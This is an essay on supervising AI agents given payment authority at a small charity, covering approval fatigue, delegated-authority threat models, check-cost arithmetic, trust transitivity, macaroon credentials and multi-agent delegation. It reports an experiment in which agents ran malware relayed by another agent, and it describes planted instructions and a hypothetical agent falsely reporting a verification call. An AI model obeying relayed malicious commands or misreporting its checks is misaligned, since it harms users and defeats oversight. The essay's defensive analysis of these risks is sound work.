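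*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the agents' requests. In a separate survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that a third of practitioners had become less careful about permission requests over time. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

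The treasurer isn't a programmer, so the closest evidence may be an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked them to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent of the seven. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 88 per cent of these people allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. They approved 32 per cent of the other six actions.

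Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action. A standing rule helps only if it decides in advance whether an action is allowed, as a rule against paying unlisted accounts would.

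A person can also read a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a request to pay a caterer £450 looks fine unless the treasurer can see that the charity paid the same bill last month.

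### Authority that outlasts its reason

A grant of authority can also go wrong after a careful person has approved it. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes five ways delegated authority fails. It is a draft published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity.

| Authority is not properly… | What goes wrong | Example at the charity |
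| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded | The agent has more authority than the task needs, or has it for too long | The agent gets the treasurer's full bank login |
| Attested | No reliable record links an action to the person who authorised it | The bank's log shows every payment as hers |
| Enforced | The system checks authority when it grants it, but not when the agent acts | She withdraws permission on Tuesday, and the agent still pays on Wednesday |
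| Authenticated | Someone else acts under the agent's identity | A thief uses the agent's access code |
| Interpreted | The agent stays within its permissions but defeats the user's purpose | The agent pays a duplicate invoice |

The draft catalogues problems but doesn't measure how common they are. Its most useful point is that a credential records what an agent may do but not why, so the credential can keep working after the reason for it is gone. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution".

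The charity's grant has this weakness. If the agent pays all 40 invoices, totalling £18,000, on the first morning, it can still spend £2,000 before the 48 hours run out. A dishonest supplier that has already received £450 could send a false invoice that afternoon and collect another £1,050, the rest of its £1,500 limit. The payment program would allow the payment because the supplier is on the list and the grant still has money and time left.

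Bucci and colleagues also want systems to track whether the person who granted the authority can still direct or withdraw it. If the treasurer is in hospital, the agent's questions go unanswered and nobody else can stop payments. The draft describes five conditions, from normal to permanently incapacitated, and suggests transferring authority to someone the person chose beforehand if they become unresponsive. Software would infer the condition partly from the person's behaviour, which seems risky because it might mistake a holiday for an illness. The draft does not specify who should make the final decision. For a small charity, it would be simpler to let the chair stop the agent too.

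### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong, and the charity loses the full amount each time. A check takes £2 of the treasurer's time and catches every error. For an invoice worth V pounds, checking saves an average of 0.01 × V, so it pays for itself when

0.01 × V > 2, or V > £200.

Suppose 25 of the 40 invoices are above £200 and total £16,000, while the other 15 total £2,000. The treasurer could follow any of these policies:

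| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check none | £0 | £180 | £180 |
| Check all 40 | £80 | £0 | £80 |
| Check the 25 above £200 | £50 | £20 | £70 |

The agent saves the charity £90 on the batch before counting errors and checks. With no checks, its errors would cost the charity more than that.

More generally, a check pays when the invoice is worth more than

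cost of the check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught).

If the treasurer caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, checking would be worthwhile only for payments above about £1,470. That is close to the most the agent can pay any supplier, so a few careful checks are likely to be worth more than many careless ones. If the charity could usually recover half of a wrong payment, the original threshold would double to £400.

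### What 300 clean invoices show

The treasurer doesn't know the agent's true error rate, but she can estimate an upper limit from its record. An agent that got 1 per cent of invoices wrong would have only about a one in twenty chance of paying 300 similar ones without a mistake. A record of 300 invoices with no mistakes therefore puts the error rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. For any record without mistakes, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

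So after 300 clean invoices, the cautious choice would be to keep checking those above £200. To justify dropping checks on invoices of up to £1,500, she would need to show an error rate below about 0.13 per cent (2 ÷ 1,500). That would take about 2,250 clean invoices, or nearly five years at 40 a month. The vendor will probably have replaced the model by then, and the record may not apply to the new one. A single failure in the first 300 would raise the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6 per cent and lower the threshold for checking to about £125.

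The record should include only payments that someone compared with the original invoices. If nobody checked, "no failures" means only that nobody complained. The calculation also doesn't cover new tasks.

The 300 invoices show the treasurer how often the agent fails on ordinary cases, but not how it would handle false invoices planted by a fraudster, who looks for an unusual case on which it fails every time. A fraudster who learned that she never checks invoices below £200 could also send one for £195.

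### What to approve and what to sample

The treasurer should approve anything at the edge of the agent's scope, such as a new supplier, a change of bank details or a payment above the limit, especially if it would be hard to undo. Baier's account supports this rule because these decisions were never in the agent's care. Capability security supports it too, since the agent lacks permission to make them and has to ask. Similarly, 65 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted a check-in before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted one when instructions were ambiguous.

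For ordinary payments, she could approve the whole batch from one list, with doubtful invoices at the top and links to the original documents. She would then make one decision instead of 40, and a duplicate would be easier to spot. If she rejects a payment, she should say whether the problem is that invoice or the supplier. Salerno and colleagues recommend this kind of distinction so that an agent can tell whether a person is refusing one action or the whole approach.

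She should also check the invoices above £200, and a random sample of the smaller ones, against the originals before the money goes out. Checking one in five of the 15 small invoices would cost £6 a month. If a supplier sent seven false bills for £195 each over a year, she would have a 79 per cent chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.8⁷).

Hardin's account supports random checks because the supplier and the company selling the agent could both lose business. The agent may have no such stake, but the checks still provide evidence of how well it works. They also help with a problem Baier raises, that harm can pass for honest judgement, as when an agent always pays one supplier first.

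The charity can check the treasurer as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject something. It also suggests planting incorrect proposals, which can't take effect, to see whether reviewers notice them. The chair could slip a false invoice into the batch every few months. If the treasurer approved it, the charity would know that its approval step provided little protection.

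### When to widen the scope

A treasurer who is tired of an agent's requests has a reason to change how she supervises it, but no reason to think it has become more reliable. Before she widens its scope, she should have a record of checked work on the kind of task she wants to add. Hardin's view that trust should follow evidence about a particular matter supports this rule.

It is better to change one thing at a time. If she raises the payment limit and adds a new type of invoice in the same month, she won't know which change caused any new errors. Larger sums need particular care. Even if the error rate stays at 1 per cent, raising a payment from £1,500 to £5,000 increases the expected loss from £15 to £50. There is also little evidence that being trusted makes an AI agent more trustworthy, though Pettit and McGeer think it can have that effect on a person.

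Starting with a narrow scope also avoids having to tighten a wide one later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI do things that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and only 49 per cent said they could audit every action an agent took. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict agents once they understand them better, but rarely get to that point.

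### When authority should end

The agent's permission to pay should end once the agent has paid or returned all 40 invoices, or after 48 hours if that comes sooner. The time limit is only a backup, because Bucci and colleagues are right that authority should last no longer than the reason for it. Hinchman would agree, since he thinks a promise can stop requiring an action once the action no longer serves its purpose. With capability security, the payment program can count the invoices and switch off the agent's access after the last one.

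The treasurer should stop payments sooner if she finds planted instructions, if the seller replaces the model, or if neither she nor the chair can be reached. When the program can't confirm that the agent still has permission, it should refuse to pay. A late payment may annoy a supplier, but it is easier to put right than a payment to a fraudster. Even with a working stop switch, a payment may go out just as she presses it.

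The charity needn't end the arrangement after one blocked payment. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can try a safer approach. Auto mode stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The charity could set lower limits, since payments are harder to undo than most code changes.

How much authority the treasurer withdraws after an error should depend partly on whether the agent reported honestly. If the agent misreads a digit and reports that the scan was unclear, she might stop giving it poor scans but let it keep its other work. Baier thought trusters should forgive some honest misjudgements. If the agent reports that it confirmed a new account by telephone when it made no call, the treasurer should withdraw all its authority, even if the account details turn out to be correct. Hawley's view of trust supports this if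 the agent had a commitment to report truthfully. The treasurer also relies partly on the agent's reports to decide which payments to check, and she can no longer trust them.

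## Whether trust passes from one agent to the next

The paying agent's work depends on the reading agent, which the treasurer didn't choose and may not know about. Even if she has good reason to trust the paying agent, and the paying agent has good reason to rely on the reading agent, it may not follow that she has good reason to trust the reading agent. Logicians call a relation transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "is a friend of" isn't, since a friend's friend may be a stranger.

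### Reliance passes along, but trust may not

In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, the philosopher Mark Alfano argues that reliance is transitive but trust isn't. If you rely on a pilot to fly you to London, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane, then you rely on the ground crew too. Alfano means that your safety in fact depends on them, whether or not you expect anything of them. Trust depends on what you think, so you can trust the pilot and distrust the crew.

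Alfano still thinks something has gone wrong when trust fails to pass along. If you tell a friend your secrets and find out that she tells everything to her brother, whom you distrust, you will probably stop telling her things. Similarly, if a manager learns that an employee has passed part of a job to a contractor the manager distrusts, she may take the job away and start to doubt the employee's judgement. Alfano's view seems right when someone passes on what you entrusted to them, but it doesn't apply if your friend trusts her brother only to fix her boiler.

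Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure could break the rules. Trust in this sense is a kind of reliance, so it does pass from one agent to the next. The reading agent is a trusted component whether or not the treasurer knows it exists. Christianson (2013), in *Living in an impossible world*, calls involuntary transitivity "corrosive" because it denies people control over the risks they face, and even knowledge of them. The treasurer can't decide how closely to check the reading agent if nobody has told her about it.

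### Why the grounds may not carry over

You may trust your doctor with your health and know that she trusts a certain mechanic with her car. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out in *Transitivity in Trust* that this gives you a reason to use the mechanic only if you think she is a good judge of mechanics. If garages regularly swindle her, you can infer very little from her trust.

The gap remains even when the task is the same. In another of their examples, John trusts Mary to organise scientific meetings, and Mary trusts Peter to organise them. To trust Peter, John still has to assume that someone who is good at organising meetings is also good at judging other organisers. That assumption is often reasonable with people. In *The Topology of Communities of Trust* (2016), Alfano notes that pianists are better than most people at judging pianists. The assumption may not be reasonable with language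 models, since an agent that pays invoices well could be poor at noticing when another agent has misread one.

Mary may also accept risks that John wouldn't, so Peter can be good enough for her but not for him.

Peter's reasons for doing a good job for Mary may not apply to John either. Falcone and Castelfranchi think competence carries over more easily than willingness. Peter is probably just as skilled whoever asks him, but he may work hard for Mary because they are old friends, or because her confidence in him makes him try harder. If he works for the money, John can pay him too. Hardin's account also implies that willingness may not carry over, since Peter's interest in keeping his relationship with Mary going gives him no reason to serve a stranger.

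Now suppose Mary organises the meeting herself but hands registration to Peter and sponsorship to Alice, and is ready to step in if either falls behind. John can reasonably rely on the three of them together even if he wouldn't rely on Peter alone, because he couldn't fill in for Peter as Mary can. Likewise, a reading agent may be good enough for a charity whose payment program takes every account number from a register, but not for one without a register.

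### What a recommendation is worth

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang distinguishes functional trust, which is trusting someone to do a task, from referral trust, which is trusting them to recommend someone else for it. If Alice asks Bob for a mechanic and he suggests Claire, Alice needs referral trust in Bob, but she doesn't have to think he could fix a car. Bob needs functional trust in Claire.

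One of Jøsang's methods multiplies trust in an adviser's recommendations by the adviser's confidence in the person recommended. Suppose Alice gives Bob's recommendations a weight of 0.8, and Bob's confidence in Claire as a mechanic is 0.9. Alice's confidence in Claire is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 counts as uncertainty rather than distrust, because a poor adviser's recommendation doesn't show that Claire is a bad mechanic.

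People's trust may not behave like a product of two numbers, even though the product is easy to calculate. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* warns that any simple mathematical model of human trust will predict rather poorly, and proposes treating a recommendation as evidence. On that approach, Bob's recommendation helps Alice only if he is more likely to recommend a good mechanic than a bad one.

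Suppose 70 per cent of the mechanics in town are honest. Bob knows about cars, and would recommend 80 per cent of the honest ones and 20 per cent of the dishonest ones. The chance that a mechanic he recommends is honest is

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90 per cent.

If Bob knows nothing about cars and would recommend 60 per cent of each kind, the same calculation gives 70 per cent, the figure Alice started with. She learns nothing from his recommendation, however much she trusts him in other matters.

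Alfano concludes that if C trusts B and B trusts D, C has a reason to trust D, though other reasons can outweigh it. By his test, trust in a stranger through an intermediary is sound if it would survive getting to know the stranger directly. C's reason is stronger if B vouches for D, meaning that B accepts responsibility for D's failures. An AI agent can't do much to vouch for another because, as Bucci and colleagues point out, only the person or institution behind an agent can be punished for its misconduct. The company that sells the paying agent would have to vouch for the reading agent instead.

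### How errors build up

Suppose a job passes through four agents, each of which does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the job succeeds only if all four do. If their failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. For the whole job to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each agent would have to succeed about 98.7 per cent of the time.

The failures may not be independent, particularly if the agents run on the same model. Overlapping failures would make this kind of chain more reliable. The chain would succeed 95 per cent of the time if all four agents failed on the same difficult jobs, but 80 per cent of the time if no two ever failed on the same job.

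Shared failures do more harm when one agent checks another. If the reading agent misreads 5 per cent of invoices, and a second agent independently misses 5 per cent of those errors, only 0.25 per cent of invoices get through with a mistake. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same smudged scans, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues call dependence on a few underlying models "cognitive monoculture" and warn that it could cause cascading failures. A treasurer who buys a second agent to check the first should ask which model it uses.

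### How authority narrows along a chain

Software can make sure that each agent passes on no more authority than it holds. Bucci and colleagues argue that a system has to enforce this every time one agent delegates to another, because a limit set at the start doesn't automatically apply to later agents. They also advise against banning onward delegation altogether, because an agent that can't hand over a small part of its access may share all of it.

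*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that anyone can narrow but nobody can widen. It uses a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with both can compute the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the key.

Suppose the charity's payment program also controls access to the invoices and has a secret key, K. It issues the paying agent a macaroon for the 40 invoices. The paying agent adds two restrictions before passing a copy to the reading agent. The signatures are as follows:

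- s₀ = HMAC(K, serial number)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "these 40 invoices only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice 17 only")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "before 10.15 a.m.")

The paying agent holds s₁, so it can compute s₂ and s₃ without contacting the program. The reading agent receives the serial number, the three restrictions and s₃. It can add a fourth restriction by using s₃ as the next key. To remove "invoice 17 only", it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₃. When the reading agent asks for an invoice, the program recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with s₃. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. Adding "any invoice" would achieve nothing, because "invoice 17 only" would still apply.

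Unlike a forwarder, a macaroon needs no intermediate program to pass on requests. A restriction can also require fresh proof from somebody else, such as confirmation that the treasurer hasn't withdrawn permission. The main drawback is that only the issuing service can verify a macaroon. Anyone who steals one can also use it within its restrictions, so it should be kept in the software around the model, like a password. Birgisson and colleagues built a prototype and measured its performance, but for ordinary web services, because today's kind of AI agent didn't exist yet.

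Narrowing each grant doesn't necessarily limit the total. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation between agents can branch and merge. If a supplier's limit were £1,500 and the paying agent appointed two helpers who could each pay up to that amount, together they could pay the supplier £3,000. The payment program therefore has to keep one running total for all the agents.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six types of delegation, most of which can be combined.

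| Type | What it allows | Example at the charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Anything the delegator can do | The agent gets the treasurer's entire bank login |
| Scoped | Some actions or resources | The agent can read the 40 invoices |
| Conditional | Use in stated circumstances | It can read them only from the charity's own network |
| Depth-bounded | A fixed number of further handovers | The paying agent can appoint a reading agent, which can appoint nobody |
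| Temporal | Use for a fixed period | The permission lasts 48 hours |
| Group | Use once several people agree | Raising the limit takes both the treasurer and the chair |

In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent can open a folder only if it is currently working in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to, and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open the folder. If that person loses access, so does every agent whose authority depends on them. Ibrahim and Li proved that adding these rules preserves people's existing permissions, and measured the extra running time on large artificial permission models. They sketch how to add depth limits and group approval but leave both out of the core design. They tested whether the permission system works, but not how well agents choose their helpers.

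### Google DeepMind's proposal

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes a whole process for handing work from one agent to another but reports no experiments on it.

The delegating agent would first assess the task. Besides how easily someone can check or undo the result, the paper lists the task's complexity, importance, uncertainty, duration and cost, the resources it needs, the rules that constrain it, how much sensitive background information it involves, and how far success is a matter of taste. Some small, safe tasks aren't worth formally delegating, so the agent would do those itself.

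It would divide a larger task until somebody could check the result of each part, which is a useful rule for the charity. Anyone can compare a reported account number with the one on the invoice, so the paying agent can delegate reading the invoice. But nobody can tell from the invoice whether the supplier has really changed banks, so that part should go to a person.

Agents would then bid for the work, and the delegating agent would consider their reputations. Tomašev and colleagues use "reputation" for an agent's public record and "trust" for a particular delegator's judgement about whether the agent can do the task as intended. An agent could build an excellent reputation by accepting only easy tasks. As one remedy, they suggest replacing the single score with separate signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. That would suit scoped trust, since a delegator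 could look for evidence about the task at hand. Agents with weaker records would face spending caps and closer supervision, and a sudden drop in reputation would cancel an agent's permissions all along the chain.

The chosen agent would receive only the permissions needed for its part of the task. The paper suggests using tokens based on macaroons to grant these permissions. It notes that an agent may need a separate permission to appoint others, because an agent that can do a job isn't necessarily good at judging which other agents can do it.

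Checking becomes harder when A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C. A may have no contract with C and no way to watch it. Under the proposal, B monitors C and sends A a signed report, which might include a quality score of 0.87 for C's finished part. A would judge how well B monitors others, perhaps relying on a third party's certification of B's methods. Responsibility would also pass through B, so if C's mistake cost A money, A would claim compensation from B, and B would claim it from C.

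The signature shows that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, but B may still be wrong about C. The treasurer also can't learn from a score of 0.87 which invoices C misread. Certification helps only if the certifier is a good judge of monitoring, so A still needs referral trust in someone.

The rule about responsibility is more promising, because it gives B's owner a reason to check C's work. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents put down a deposit that they could lose if the work proved faulty. This would give the company that supplied the agent the kind of stake Hardin describes. For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for fresh authority.

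Existing systems fall short of this. According to the paper, the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different companies work together, treats a task as complete when the other agent marks it complete, with no further verification.

### How agents respond to other agents

Many of these proposals assume that an agent will treat another agent's request with some care. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which one agent passed another a command that ran malicious software. Every model tested carried it out, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of them had resisted identical commands from a human user or in a document. The attack didn't require any clever wording. The agents also answered the user's question correctly, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

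These models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. But the result is a good example of how an agent's willingness to comply can depend on who is asking. A user who had seen an agent refuse her own dangerous requests would have been wrong to expect it to refuse such requests from another agent.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that bear on whether trust passes between agents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows another AI agent to act as Claude's user or operator. Whether a party counts as one depends on its role, not on whether it is human. Claude should treat instructions from an agent in neither role as information, not orders. If an agent relays an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action.

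OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool output has no authority by default, and this presumably covers a report that another agent returns through a tool. Both companies' rules would therefore let the paying agent use the reading agent's report without obeying instructions in it. Anthropic's rules are more explicit about approvals that pass through several agents.

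In the 2025 experiment, though, the command came from the agent that had assigned the work and was arguably in the user's role, so a rule against obeying reports wouldn't have helped. The second agent needed to refuse whatever it would have refused from a human in that role, as Anthropic's emphasis on roles seems to require.

Rules like these are better evidence of what the company is trying to achieve than of how its agent will behave, though someone applying Hawley's account might look for the agent's commitments in them.

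### What the paying agent should accept

The treasurer can justify relying on the reading agent to report an invoice's contents by pointing to a record of its reports that someone has compared with the originals. But even a perfect record wouldn't help her determine whether the invoice gives the supplier's correct bank account.

Suppose 80 per cent of the new bank details that reach the charity are genuine. A perfectly accurate reading agent would report the new account number whether it came from the supplier or a fraudster, so after its report the chance that the change is genuine is still 80 per cent. A signed report from the paying agent that the reading agent had done its job well wouldn't change that chance.

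A phone call to the number the charity already has on file is much better evidence. If such calls confirm 98 per cent of genuine changes and 2 per cent of forged ones, a confirmed change has about a 99.5 per cent chance of being genuine. A reported change should therefore be enough to hold a payment, but never to send money to the new account.

| What the reading agent reports | What the paying agent should do |
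| --- | --- |
| An ordinary bill with the account number in the register | Pay it within the limits |
| A different account number | Hold the payment and send the treasurer the original invoice |
| That the treasurer has approved the new account | Hold the payment and ask the treasurer |
| An instruction to do something else | Do nothing about it except tell the treasurer |

The reading agent needs access to one invoice at a time, for a few minutes, with no power to pay, send email or appoint another agent. A fraudster who took control of it could still make it report a false amount, but the payment program's limits would apply.

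The treasurer should also be able to see the invoices without going through the paying agent. Alfano warns about networks where people are connected only through one central person, because that person can stop the others from comparing notes. He has fraudsters and sexual predators in mind, but an honest agent at the centre can also pass on a mistake that nobody else can notice.

### Testing a chain of agents

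Researchers could repeat the 2025 experiment with current models. Each model would receive the same harmless and harmful requests from a human user, an agent in the user's role, an agent reporting back, and a document. If the models refused harmful requests from the human and from the agent in the user's role equally often, their record with people would be better evidence of how they treat other agents.

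For the charity's chain, a tester could plant false account numbers in the reading agent's reports and count how many the paying agent tried to pay. The test should use a simulated bank and no supplier register, because otherwise the payment program would block the mistakes and hide the agent's behaviour. If the agent stopped all 60 planted errors, it would probably miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar ones, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 clean invoices.

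Google DeepMind's signed reports need a similar test. Researchers could give B a mixture of good and faulty work from C and check whether B scores the good work higher. They should compare this with letting A inspect a small sample of C's work directly, which might take fewer resources and catch more faults.

Researchers could also test whether agents that are good at a task are good at judging others who do it, by measuring how accurately a range of models read invoices and how often each detects another model's misreadings. If the two abilities were closely correlated, a model's record of reading invoices accurately would be some reason to accept its assessment of another reader. Otherwise, the charity would have to test its checking agent separately.
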